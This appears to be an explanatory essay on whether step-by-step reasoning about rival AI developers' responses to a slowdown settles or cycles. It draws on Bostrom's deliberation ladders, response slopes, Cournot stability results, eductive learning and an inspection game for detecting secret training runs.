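# Reasoning step by step about rivals' responses in AI strategy, and whether it settles or cycles

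## What a chain of arguments about rivals' responses is

AI strategy is the study of what companies and governments should do about advanced artificial intelligence. The effect of an action depends partly on how others respond to it. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, called frontier models, and compete for customers, researchers and computing power. An argument about whether one of them should change course therefore tends to follow a chain of responses, in which the company acts, its rivals respond, the company responds to them, and so on. Each response counts here as one *step*. One more step can reverse the *sign* of the action, meaning whether it does good or harm on balance.

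*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next model (the long first phase of training) until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A developer in this position chooses between *racing*, developing at full speed, and *pacing*, holding development back so that safety work can keep up. If one developer chooses pacing, does that raise or lower the total risk from AI? The reasoning might go as follows.

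1. The developer slows down, and safety research gains time to catch up with what the models can do. Slowing lowers risk.
2. Rivals respond by carrying on as before, and the least careful of them may end up in front. Slowing raises risk.
3. With one serious competitor fewer at their heels, those rivals respond by cutting fewer corners before each release. Slowing lowers risk.
4. The developer responds to the loss of its lead by going back to full speed, now without the margin that it could have spent on caution. Slowing raises risk.
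5. Rivals foresee that return to full speed and respond by matching the slowdown, to keep it going. Slowing lowers risk.
6. Each developer that expects the others to hold back responds by continuing in secret. Slowing raises risk.

People in the debate have put forward most of these links in earnest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) raises the worries about the least cautious actors and about secrecy. It argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. A commenter in the forum thread *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* thinks that Anthropic's presence pushes its competitors to release with less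 care, though only by a little. The forum post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* predicts that a three-month pause would put OpenAI and Google DeepMind under enormous pressure to follow.

Someone favours slowing if they stop after an odd-numbered line and opposes it if they stop after an even-numbered one. None of the six lines includes an estimate of how large its effect is, which is a large part of the problem.

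### Bostrom's deliberation ladder

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern a *deliberation ladder* in an Oxford talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014). He defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn the conclusions a person would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. A deliberation ladder is a sequence of such considerations that bear on the same goal and point in opposing directions. Bostrom begins with a half-comic ladder about whether to vote, then turns to a serious one about whether to fund nanotechnology research. Parts of the nanotechnology ladder go back to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The slides for the talk number the steps and replace nanotechnology with "X-Tech", since the same template fits other technologies that promise both benefits and dangers. The last column below sorts the steps by kind, which Bostrom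 does not do.

| Step | Consideration | Verdict | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technology could serve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it | New fact |
| 2 | It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction | Do not fund it | New fact |
| 3 | If responsible people refrain, irresponsible people will develop it | Fund it | Rivals' response |
| 4 | The responsible people already lead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare | Do not add funds | New fact |
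| 5 | Serious preparation starts only once a big project is under way, and a project begun early runs longer | Push as hard as possible | Response of those who would prepare, plus a fact |
| 6 | Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance, if it came first, could remove the danger | Oppose funding | New fact |
| 7 | Opposition would antagonise scientists whose cooperation matters more | Do not oppose funding | Scientists' response |

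Only one of the seven steps concerns rivals. Two more predict how other people will react, and the remaining four bring in facts that were true all along. In game theory, a game consists of actors with aims who choose in view of one another's choices. Once the analyst has fixed the actors, their options and their aims, each response follows from the one before, and the analyst can work out where the sequence leads. New facts don't follow from earlier steps in this way. Nobody could have derived step 6 from step 5, or used a theorem about games to work out what step 8 would have been.

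A new value, like a new fact, can provide a reason that doesn't depend on how rivals respond. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Anyone who gives weight to deaths like this has a reason against slowing AI, even if no rival reacts. A chain of arguments about a slowdown usually mixes such considerations with predicted responses, and the first step is to separate them.

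Bostrom does not think his ladders have a natural end. He says the voting example stops only because "we ran out of steam at this point", and he sees no clear reason to think the nanotechnology example has reached its limit either. In the slides, the eighth step of the nanotechnology ladder is an ellipsis. He finds this disconcerting, since the next step may reverse the current conclusion and a person must wonder how far to trust it. He expects ladders mostly where people try to do the most good for the whole long-term future, because hardly anyone has had feedback on steering a civilisation, whereas billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and learned from the results.

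As a way of coping he offers a comparison with chess. An ideal player would follow every line of moves and countermoves to the end of the game. The number of lines grows exponentially, so real players and programs calculate some number of moves ahead, perhaps a dozen, and then judge the resulting position by a rough formula:

value = c₁ × material + c₂ × mobility + c₃ × king safety + c₄ × centre control + ...

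The weights come from the experience of masters or from machine learning. For someone who wants to reduce existential risk, Bostrom suggests a formula with terms for wisdom, international coordination, and the order in which technologies arrive. The slides also include a parenthetical remark about "quiescence search", in which a chess program looks further ahead when a position is unsettled, for example halfway through an exchange of pieces, and applies the formula only once the position has settled. The remark appears next to the advice to assume that a new argument changes the expected value of a policy by less than it first seems to.

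The comparison describes well what a sensible reasoner does, but its second half is weak for AI strategy. A chess formula gets its weights from millions of finished games, but AI strategy has none. For example, Bostrom's list of tentative judgements says he would like AI to arrive somewhat more slowly than it otherwise would. He would also like the leading project to have a long lead, ideally of many years, so that it can slow down near the end. If the leading developer slows down now, it helps delay AI but shortens its own lead, and without weights the formula can't determine whether that is better overall.

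### Responses, slopes and equilibria

Game theory gives us a way to describe how strongly each actor responds, which the six-line chain lacks. An actor's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. If a developer expects its rivals to race, and fears being overtaken more than it values extra time for testing, its best response is to race. "Best" refers to the actor's own aims, not to total risk. Even if we knew what every actor would do, we would still have to judge how dangerous the result is.

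The *response slope* is how much an actor changes its action when a rival changes its own by one unit. If our developer cuts its pace by ten units and the rival then cuts by four, the rival's slope is 0.4. If the rival instead speeds up by four, its slope is −0.4. The fear that the careless will catch up applies even when the slope is zero, because a rival that keeps its pace still catches up when our developer slows down.

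When the slope is positive, the actions are *strategic complements*, and more by one actor makes the other want to do more. Pacing is a complement if a slowdown at one company makes the others more willing to slow down. When the slope is negative, the actions are *strategic substitutes*, and more by one makes the other want to do less, as when a rival sees a slowdown as its chance to pull ahead. People disagree about which of these describes the actual race. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common intuition that Chinese laboratories would hold roughly their present speed if American ones slowed. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work closely. If American laboratories held back each new model for another six months, Chinese ones would lose about six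 months of fresh models to learn from. Their progress would slow even if they did not want it to, so a measured slope may reflect what a rival is able to do more than what it wants to do.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions, one for each actor, in which each is a best response to the others. It is a fixed point of the reasoning, because a further step changes no one's action. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If all of them took that view, and each preferred to race against racers, there would be two equilibria, one in which everyone races and one in which everyone slows or pauses. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead describes a game in which racing is the best response whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone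 slowed or paused. The only equilibrium is then a race, and the reasoning settles there almost at once. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same companies, and much of the argument over slowdowns is a disagreement about which one is.

An equilibrium is *stable* if repeated best responses lead back to it after a small disturbance. Universal pacing would be stable if one company's slightly early release drew only a mild reaction that soon faded, and unstable if it led the others to rush as well.

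Some situations have no resting point of this kind. Suppose a leader races when its rival races and paces when the rival eases off. The rival races when the leader paces, because it sees a chance to gain, and eases off to save money when the leader races. If the leader paces, the rival races, so the leader races too, the rival eases off, and the leader paces again. This is a *best-response cycle*, a loop of actions in which each is the best response to the one before. Such a game still has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which the actors choose at random with fixed probabilities and neither would gain by changing its own probabilities.

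None of these notions specifies how many steps ahead people actually reason. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player does not reason about others, and a level-k player best-responds to level k−1. Suppose that a level-0 rival in the example just described races out of habit. A level-1 leader then races. A level-3 leader thinks that the rival has foreseen this and eased off, so it paces. A *cognitive hierarchy* is a variant in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Such a leader would weigh the chance that the rival races from habit against the chance that it has thought further, and might race. In laboratory guessing games, most people reason one or two levels deep.

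The anchor, which is the initial belief about level-0 behaviour, matters as much as the depth of reasoning. Schipper and Zhou (2024) point out in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* that the theory does not explain this belief, so the analyst has to supply it, and the choice is bound to be ad hoc. If the leader had started by assuming that its rival eases off by habit, it would have reached the opposite conclusion both times.

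### Steps in thought and moves in real time

One person can work through a whole chain of this sort before anybody acts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an example in 1928, which Schipper and Zhou quote. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Moriarty on the train to Dover. He expects Moriarty to overtake him on a special train, so he gets off at a station on the way. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to that station. In that case Holmes should travel on to Dover, but then Moriarty should too. Morgenstern remarks that with so much thinking the two men might not have been able to act at all.

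Responses can also be moves that each side makes in turn and the other sees. This tradition goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 considered sellers that take turns adjusting to each other's output. Behaviour can differ between the two settings even when the best-response rule is the same.

One reason is that a player can learn about a rival from its moves. If Anthropic delays a model for some weeks and a competitor delays one too, that is evidence against the theory that the competitor always races. Schipper and Zhou develop a version of level-k reasoning for games that unfold over time, in which a player who observes a move discards any view of the opponent that the move contradicts. The player then assumes the opponent reasons at the highest level below the player's own that fits the moves so far. A further step in an imagined exchange provides no such evidence, because the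 reasoner supplies both sides, so a mistake about the rival's aims at step 2 is still there at step 6.

This makes it possible to replace a prediction with a conditional plan. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes such a plan in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan is to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and signal seriousness to China, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. This doesn't require predicting China's response in advance, provided that the losses from pausing are acceptable and China's response becomes clear in time.

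Both provisos are open to challenge. Thinking through a sixth step takes no more effort than thinking through the first, whereas real moves use up money, months and credibility. One commenter under the forum post about a unilateral pause regards it as irreversible, something Anthropic can do only once, and very unlikely to set off a global pause. Another would save it until more researchers at more laboratories share the concern. A sixth real move may also be years away, long after the first two have determined who leads.

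### Where a chain can end

In some cases the verdict settles because each response is weaker than the one that provoked it, so later steps reduce the effect of the slowdown without reversing it. For the verdict to flip at every step, as it does in the six-step example, each new response has to outweigh the combined effect of everything before it. This is a strong assumption, and people who make such arguments rarely defend it.

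In other cases the chain cycles, as with Holmes and Moriarty or the leader and its opportunistic rival. More thinking then does not help, at least in choosing a single action. A cycle in actual play is less paralysing than one in thought because the companies keep acting. The total risk then depends on how much of the time they spend racing.

The responses may also grow until they meet a limit. If developers answered every slowdown with a larger one, they would eventually stop, and if they answered every acceleration with a larger one, they would end up moving as fast as their chips, electricity and money allowed. How to judge the first small slowdown then depends on which limit the responses reach.

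Finally, the reasoner may stop early because a decision is due or the argument has become too long to follow. An observer can easily mistake this for a chain that has settled, since in both cases the reasoner states a conclusion and gives the last step as the reason. One can tell them apart by working out one more response, estimating its size, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

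## When successive responses add up to a definite sign

If each company always reacts to the other in the same proportion, the responses form a geometric series, and an analyst can add up all of them at once. The calculation requires two response slopes and a judgement of how dangerous each company's work is.

### Two developers with constant slopes

Let x₁ stand for the amount of frontier work that one developer does and x₂ for the amount that its only rival does, both in the same unit, such as the computing power each spends on training in a year. Each picks its level partly in view of the other's:

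x₁ = a₁ + r₁·x₂

x₂ = a₂ + r₂·x₁

The constant a₁ is how much the developer would do if the rival did nothing, and r₁ is the slope of the developer's response to the rival. The rival's a₂ and r₂ are defined the same way. Both companies start in equilibrium. Then the developer decides to hold back for its own reasons, perhaps a safety worry, and a₁ falls by one unit.

At step 1 the developer cuts its work by 1. At step 2 the rival changes its work by −r₂, which is an increase if r₂ is negative. At step 3 the developer reacts to the rival's change by −r₁r₂, at step 4 the rival changes by −r₁r₂², and so on. It helps to add these up in pairs, each consisting of a move by the developer and the rival's answer. The first pair comes to −(1 + r₂), and every later pair is r₁r₂ times the one before it:

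total change = −(1 + r₂) × [1 + r₁r₂ + (r₁r₂)² + ...]

If r₁r₂ lies between −1 and 1, the pairs shrink and the series has a finite sum:

total change = −(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

The denominator is then positive, so the sign depends on r₂ alone. Total activity falls unless the rival adds more than the developer took away. The developer's own later reactions affect the size of the result but not its sign. This is surprising because so much of the debate concerns the third step and after.

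Suppose a rival makes up 40 per cent of any cut (r₂ = −0.4) and a developer speeds up by half as much as its rival does (r₁ = 0.5). This is the developer in the fourth line of the six-line chain, which loses its lead and goes back towards full speed. The running totals are −1, −0.6, −0.4, −0.48, −0.52 and −0.504, and they approach −0.5, so half of the original slowdown remains. The total never turns positive.

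Total activity is not the same as total risk, since a unit of work at a careless company may do more harm than a unit at a careful one. Let w₁ and w₂ be the risk that each company creates per unit of work. The change in risk is then

−(w₁ + w₂·r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

and slowing lowers risk when w₁ + w₂·r₂ is positive. If the rival's work is three times as risky, a rival that makes up more than a third of the cut reverses the sign. In the example just given, the developer ends up 0.83 units lower and the rival 0.33 units higher. With equal weights that is an improvement, but with a rival three times as dangerous it raises risk slightly. Two people can therefore agree on every response in the chain and still disagree about the verdict, because one of them thinks worse of the rival.

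If the rival's slope is zero or positive, no choice of positive weights can make slowing harmful. ChinaTalk's estimate therefore matters a great deal. If Chinese laboratories would slow down along with American ones, whether or not they wanted to, then even strong doubts about their caution are no reason against slowing down. The weights may change, though. The third line of the six-line chain predicts that rivals will cut fewer corners when they have one less competitor close behind them, which would lower w₂, but the formula treats w₂ as fixed.

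A developer can also end the series early by committing to its lower level. If it ignores the rival's response, r₁ is zero and the total change is exactly −(1 + r₂).

### Three worked cases

The table shows the running total for three pairs of slopes. The two companies' work is equally risky in all three, so a negative total means slowing lowers risk. The bottom row gives the result of the equilibrium formula, −(1 + r₂)/(1 − r₁r₂), even for the two cases where the series has no finite sum.

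| Step | Who moves | (a) r₁ = −0.5, r₂ = −1.5 | (b) r₁ = −0.8, r₂ = −1.5 | (c) r₁ = −1.2, r₂ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Rival | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | Developer | −0.25 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| 4 | Rival | +0.875 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| 5 | Developer | +0.31 | −0.34 | −1.04 |
| 6 | Rival | +1.16 | +1.82 | −2.48 |
| 7 | Developer | +0.73 | +0.09 | −0.75 |
| 8 | Rival | +1.37 | +2.68 | +0.98 |
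| Formula | | +2 | −2.5 | −0.91 |

In case (a) the rival is aggressive, adding one and a half units for every unit the developer gives up, and the developer partly gives way when the rival pushes ahead. The verdict on whether slowing raises or lowers risk changes at steps 2, 3 and 4, then stays the same. Since r₁r₂ is 0.75, each exchange is three quarters the size of the last. In the limit, the developer shrinks by four units and the rival grows by six, so the total tends to +2 and slowing raises risk.

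All three changes of sign come from stopping halfway through an exchange. After k complete exchanges, the total is the final total multiplied by 1 − (r₁r₂)ᵏ. This factor is positive whenever the series converges, so the total already has its final sign after step 2. An analyst who stops after any of the rival's responses therefore gets the right sign, but may get the wrong one by stopping after the developer's move. Bostrom's remark about chess programs that look further ahead in the middle of an exchange of pieces fits this case well.

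Case (b) is the same as (a), except that the developer gives way more readily. Now r₁r₂ is 1.2, so each exchange is a fifth larger than the last. The total changes sign five times, then stays positive and grows without bound. Yet the equilibrium formula gives −2.5, a large fall in activity, so anyone who compared the old and new equilibria would recommend the slowdown.

In case (c), the rival copies the developer one for one, and the developer does the opposite of what the rival does, by a larger amount. When both have slowed, the developer sees an opening and speeds up, the rival follows, the developer backs off, and the rival follows again. The product of their responses is −1.2, so each exchange is 1.2 times as large as the last and goes in the opposite direction. The total is well below zero after steps 2, 6 and 10 and above zero after steps 4, 8 and 12, and adding more steps never settles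 its sign.

### Why an unstable equilibrium misleads

The formula correctly locates the point at which both companies would be content after the change, but it doesn't show that they will move there. In case (b), the equilibrium is unstable, so their responses move them away from it.

Paul Samuelson addressed this problem in 1941 and 1942 with what he called the correspondence principle. To predict how an equilibrium shifts when conditions change, one should also ask how the actors behave on the way to the new one. Assuming that the equilibrium is stable often settles the direction of the shift. Honkapohja (2003), writing with George Evans, recalls that the principle became a standard tool of economic theory in the 1950s and 1960s. In the two-developer model, it amounts to checking that r₁r₂ lies between −1 and 1 before using the formula.

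Samuelson's idea has a precise version for games in which all the actions are strategic complements. In *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, Echenique (2002) considers a change in outside conditions that makes actors want to do more, and proves that the learning process that follows involves higher actions. If the equilibrium an analyst has chosen moves down instead, that equilibrium must be unstable.

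Both slopes are negative in case (b), but because there are only two actors, we can turn it into a game of complements by reversing the scale on which we measure one of them. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) describes this method and credits it to the economist Xavier Vives. Here, we can measure the developer by its restraint, meaning how much work it forgoes, and the rival by its activity as before. More restraint by the developer makes the rival want to do more, and more activity by the rival makes the developer want to show more restraint, so both slopes are now positive.

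Echenique's result then applies. The developer's safety worry pushes it towards more restraint, so its restraint and its rival's activity should both rise. The equilibrium formula instead predicts that both fall, with the developer doing five units more than before and its rival seven and a half units less. A prediction that goes in the opposite direction to the initial push is a sign of an unstable equilibrium. The reversal is easy to see in the two companies' separate changes, but not in the total change of −2.5, which looks sensible on its own.

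### More than two developers

The AI frontier has more than two companies, and additional competitors can make an equilibrium unstable even if no single company reacts strongly. The classic example is Cournot's model, in which each seller decides how much to produce. Theocharis showed in 1960 that if demand is linear, each extra unit costs the same to make, and all sellers adjust at the same time, output settles with two sellers, oscillates without end with three, and diverges with four or more.

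Puu (2008) gives the short argument for this in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*. In such a market, each seller's best response has a slope of −½ to the *combined* output of the others. If all n sellers are one unit above equilibrium, each seller faces combined output from the others that is n − 1 units above equilibrium, and responds by producing (n − 1)/2 units below its own equilibrium level. The disturbance changes direction every round. With two sellers it halves each time, with three it stays the same size, and with four it grows by half.

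The same slopes give a striking answer if the sellers are AI developers and one of them decides to do one unit less. All of them respond at once in each round, and the changes in total activity run as follows:

- With two developers the totals are −1, −0.5, −0.75 and −0.625, and they settle at about −0.67.
- With three developers the totals are −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on for ever.
- With four developers the totals are −1, +0.5, −1.75 and +1.625, and the swings keep growing.

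The equilibrium formula for this market gives a fall in total activity of 2/(n + 1), or 0.4 with four developers. So the slowdown would always lower total activity if the developers reached the new equilibrium, but four developers responding simultaneously never reach it.

Puu found that the economist Tord Palander had stated the general condition two decades before Theocharis. For responses to settle, the slope multiplied by the number of rivals each competitor faces must be less than one in size: |(n − 1)·r| < 1. A slope of −½ is steep, and if each developer offset only a tenth of what the others did, the responses of ten developers would still settle.

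Puu also thinks the usual reading of the result wrongly blames instability on the number of firms. A firm whose costs never rise as it expands could grow without limit, so each added firm is potentially a very large one. He gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms rises, and the instability disappears. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors*, a 2015 reply to Theocharis, drops the assumption that all firms decide in the same way and finds that extra competitors may then make stability more likely. Frontier developers resemble Theocharis's few large firms more than Puu's many small ones, but they run into shortages of chips and electricity, and a company already at its limit can't speed up in response to rivals.

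### Games in which the responses must settle

All of this relied on constant slopes, which no real company has. There are also general theorems that need much less.

The most useful results concern games of strategic complements. Milgrom and Roberts assume that each actor has a lowest and a highest option, that payoffs meet a mild continuity condition, and that an actor gains more from raising its action when the others raise theirs. If an actor chooses several things at once, such as spending and hiring, doing more of one must not reduce the gain from doing more of another. The response slopes may vary and be steep.

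Milgrom and Roberts then consider a process that eliminates every option that is worse than some other option whatever the rivals do, then eliminates those that have become inferior now that the rivals' bad options are gone, and so on. The options that survive all lie between a lowest and a highest Nash equilibrium. They show that play ends up between the same two bounds under a very broad class of learning rules, including repeated best responses. Both bounds move up, or stay where they are, when something makes the actors want to do more.

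Suppose that developers' frontier work is complementary, so that each wants to race harder when others do and ease off when others do. A lasting reason for one company to go slower can then lower, but not raise, the highest and lowest equilibrium levels of frontier work. If the companies start in equilibrium and adjust by best responses, each response is either a further slowdown or no change, so later responses can't reverse the initial slowdown. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing only the direction in which each company reacts, not how strongly.

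Two of Milgrom and Roberts's examples bear on whether frontier work is a complement. One is an arms race between two countries, each of which gains from having more arms than the other but gains less from each further increase in its advantage. A country that has fallen behind then values extra arms more, so the arms are complements. The other is a race to be first to patent an invention, from a 1981 model by Jennifer Reinganum. Its payoffs don't meet the conditions, but their logarithms do, and that is enough for the conclusions to hold.

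In the arms-race example, if a country gave up once it was too far behind, extra arms on the leading side would discourage it from arming, and the slope of its response would instead be negative in that region. An AI company that can no longer afford the next training run is in roughly this position.

The example also depends on what counts as the action. When the countries accumulate arms over many years, the theorem works if one compares the stocks they hold each year, but not the amounts they invest each year. A claim that AI developers "match each other" should therefore specify whether they match spending, model releases or accumulated capabilities.

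Milgrom and Roberts also warn that the two bounds may lie so far apart that the theorem rules out almost nothing. If everyone racing and everyone pacing are both equilibria, the theorem implies only what we already knew, that play will end up somewhere between a full race and a full stop.

Reversing one actor's scale solved case (b), but it works only with two actors. If three developers' work is substitutes, reversing the first developer's scale makes its work a complement to that of the other two, but those two remain substitutes for each other. Reversing the second's scale as well makes the first and second substitutes again. Responses can then fail to settle, as with Theocharis's three sellers, who cycle forever.

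*Potential games*, whose theory Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out in 1996, provide a different guarantee. In these games, whenever one actor alone improves its own position, a single quantity called the potential rises by exactly as much as that actor gains. Because every improvement raises the potential, actors who improve one at a time can never return to an earlier combination of choices. If they also have finitely many options, they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

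Theocharis's market is a potential game, although its sellers have a continuous range of options. It fails to settle because the sellers all move at once, so each responds to a situation that the others are changing. If four sellers each start one unit above equilibrium and take turns, none is more than about 0.41 units away after two rounds. If they move together, each is 2.25 units away by then and getting further. AI companies that announce their plans at different times, and look at one another's announcements before they decide, are more likely to settle than companies that all fix their annual budgets in the same month.

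However, potential games are a narrow class. Two companies with constant but different slopes can fall outside it, as in case (c). In *Dynamics in near potential games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo observe that simple adjustment processes generally do not converge outside such special classes. They study games close to potential games, expecting play in both to be similar.

### Reaching the equilibrium by reasoning alone

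The theorems about learning assume that companies act, watch and adjust. But much of the argument over AI slowdowns takes place before anyone has acted, and reaching an equilibrium by reasoning alone is harder. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, worked out when this is possible. "Eductive" refers to what people can deduce about each other's forecasts without experience of the situation.

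His example is a market of many small farmers who must decide how much to plant before they know the price. In the simplest version, consumers buy A − B·p at price p, and farmers plant C·p if they expect price p. With A = 12, B = 2 and C = 1, the equilibrium price is 4, and a farmer can work this out by reasoning alone. Nobody will buy at a price above 6, so no farmer will plant more than is profitable at that price. The whole crop is therefore at most 6 units, which means the price must be at least 3. But then the crop will be at least 3 units, so the price can't exceed 4.5. That limits the crop to 4.5 units, so the price must be at least 3.75. Repeating these steps narrows the range toward 4.

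This works only if B is greater than C, meaning consumers respond to the price more than farmers do. With B = 1 and C = 2, the equilibrium price is still 4 and consumers would buy nothing above 12. Farmers who expected a price of 12 would plant 24 units, more than consumers would take even for free. The reasoner learns only that the price is between 0 and 12, and further reasoning does not narrow that range. Each price in it could be supported by some chain of reasonable beliefs.

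Guesnerie's condition has the same form as Palander's. If the other farmers together plant one more unit, the price falls and a farmer's best response is to plant less. These reductions add up to C/B units across all farmers, and the condition requires that total to be less than one. Unlike Palander's, it assumes that each farmer knows the demand and cost curves, knows that all farmers are rational, knows that they all know this, and so on without end. Guesnerie himself says that this goes far beyond ordinary individual rationality. AI developers don't meet this assumption, since observers can't even agree whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

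Guesnerie compares his test with a rule for learning over time, in which farmers forecast next year's price as a weighted average of their last forecast and the price they have just seen. He shows that pure reasoning reaches the equilibrium exactly when this rule reaches it for every possible weight. So in some markets reasoning fails, but learning succeeds if farmers adjust their forecasts cautiously enough. In the example with C = 2, farmers who give their old forecast a weight of more than one third converge on the price of 4 from any start near it.

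Case (c) can be made to settle in the same way. If the developer and its rival each move only halfway towards their best response in every round, the swings die out and total activity settles 0.91 units below where it began, so slowing does lower risk. Case (b) still diverges, however small the steps, because the responses keep moving activity in the same direction and do not overshoot.

It also helps if some players can observe others' choices before making their own. Guesnerie lets half the farmers plant first while the other half watch, and finds that the permissible ratio of supply response to demand response near the equilibrium rises from 1 to 2. He conjectures, without proof, that it would rise to n with n groups planting in turn. He also shows that when slopes vary, a gentle slope at the equilibrium is sufficient only if everyone already believes that the price will stay within some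 range around the equilibrium price. A government could create that belief by credibly promising to keep the price above a floor or below a ceiling. A verified cap on training runs might do the same for AI developers by ruling out the extreme plans that each would otherwise have to consider.

The test becomes much harder to pass when today's decisions depend on a long future. *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models* (Evans, Guesnerie and McGough, 2014) applied it to a standard model of the whole economy, in which people plan for both the near and the distant future. Their plans are so sensitive to their expectations that reasoning alone never leads to the equilibrium, even if everyone starts by considering only small departures from it. AI companies also make investments that pay off only if their expectations about rivals several years ahead are right, so they probably can't settle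 on a common forecast by reasoning alone, although nobody has applied Guesnerie's test to them.

### What constant slopes leave out

The linear model lets activity rise or fall without limit. In reality, a company's activity can't fall below zero or exceed what its computing power allows, and in an unstable case these limits determine whether total activity rises or falls. Suppose the slopes are those of case (b) and both companies start at 5 units, for a total of 10. The developer then lowers a₁ by one. If the rival has enough chips to expand to 12 units, the developer ends at 0 and the rival at 12, so total activity rises to 12. If the rival's chips limit it to 9 units, the developer ends at 0.8 and the rival at 9, so total activity falls slightly, to 9.8.

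Delay matters because each running total holds for a while before the next response changes it. If every response in case (a) takes six months, activity is below its starting level for the first half-year, above it for the second, below it for the third, and above it from then on. Until shortly before the end of the second year, the total frontier work done since the cut stays below what it would have been otherwise. For someone who thinks the dangerous period will be over by then, or that safety researchers need just one more year, the relevant totals are the early ones rather than the final +2.

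Real companies also have thresholds. Anthropic's conditional willingness to pause, read literally, implies a slope of zero while even one rival holds out, then a sudden drop in its own pace once the last one joins. An analyst who measured Anthropic's reaction to small slowdowns elsewhere would find none, and would be wrong to expect the same for a joint slowdown.

If every leading developer had such a threshold, a slowdown by one would change only that developer's activity, and only while the slowdown lasted. If all except one slowed down, however, the last might slow down too, which could move the whole group to a different equilibrium. No single slope describes both cases, so an estimate of the effect of one company's pause can't be scaled up to predict the effect of four companies pausing.

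## When responses cycle, and how common cycles are

Each developer in a joint slowdown may be tempted to keep training in secret, as the last line of the six-line chain predicts. Someone therefore has to check for secret training, but step-by-step reasoning about whether to check never settles.

### An inspection game

Suppose a rival has promised to match our developer's slowdown. Every month the rival either complies or trains in secret, and a monitor either checks or does not. The monitor loses 1 unit whenever it checks, but a check always uncovers secret training in time to prevent harm. If the rival trains in secret and the monitor does not check, the rival gains 4 units and does 10 units of harm, which the monitor counts as its own loss. If the monitor catches the rival, the rival loses 6 units. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives the rival's payoff first.

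| | Monitor checks | Monitor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Rival complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Rival trains in secret | −6, −1 | 4, −10 |

Best responses run round the table in a loop:

1. The monitor is not checking, so the rival trains in secret.
2. The rival is training in secret, so the monitor starts to check.
3. The monitor is checking, so the rival complies.
4. The rival is complying, so the monitor saves the cost and stops checking.

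The game still has a mixed equilibrium. If the monitor checks with probability q, secret training earns the rival 4(1 − q) − 6q on average, or 4 − 10q. Complying earns 0, so the rival is indifferent when q = 0.4. If the rival trains in secret with probability p, the monitor loses 10p on average by skipping the check and 1 by checking, so it is indifferent when p = 0.1. In equilibrium, the monitor checks in 40 per cent of months and the rival trains in secret in 10 per cent.

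The monitor therefore has no fixed answer to whether it should check. The rival complies when it is sure a check is coming, which makes the check a waste, and cheats when it is sure there won't be one. The monitor can only decide how often to check, and it must keep the rival from predicting which months it will choose.

Going round the loop is much worse than mixing. If each of the four situations lasts equally long, the rival trains in secret half the time, and the monitor loses 3 units a month on average and the rival 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, the monitor loses 1 and the rival nothing. The difference can even determine whether the slowdown raises or lowers risk. Suppose the slowdown raises risk by 10 units in a month of undetected secret training and lowers it by 2 in any other month. On the loop, secret training goes undetected in one month in four, so the slowdown raises risk by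 1 unit on average. In the mixed equilibrium, this happens in only 6 per cent of months, so the slowdown lowers risk by about 1.3 units on average.

A harsher penalty does not reduce cheating here. If the rival loses 16 units when caught instead of 6, the monitor checks half as often, but the rival still cheats in 10 per cent of months because p depends only on the monitor's payoffs. Halving the cost of a check halves the cheating.

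The monitor does better still if it can bind itself in advance. A public commitment to check slightly more than 40 per cent of months, chosen at random, deters the rival altogether and costs about 0.4 units a month. The commitment has to be binding, because a monitor whose rival always complies would like to stop checking. A treaty body with a fixed budget for random inspections might be able to bind itself this way, but a competitor that decides each month whether to check probably would not.

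### Learning from the record of past play

Few real actors compute mixed equilibria, but they might reach one by tracking each other's past choices. In *fictitious play*, a learning rule from around 1950, each player plays a best response to how often the other has chosen each option so far. A monitor following this rule checks whenever the rival has cheated in more than 10 per cent of past months, which requires it to learn eventually what happened in the months it didn't check. The rival cheats whenever the monitor has checked in fewer than 40 per cent of past months. Both keep switching, but the frequencies approach the equilibrium.

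Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies settle this way in every two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) describe fictitious play as the first of many rules that reach equilibrium in such games.

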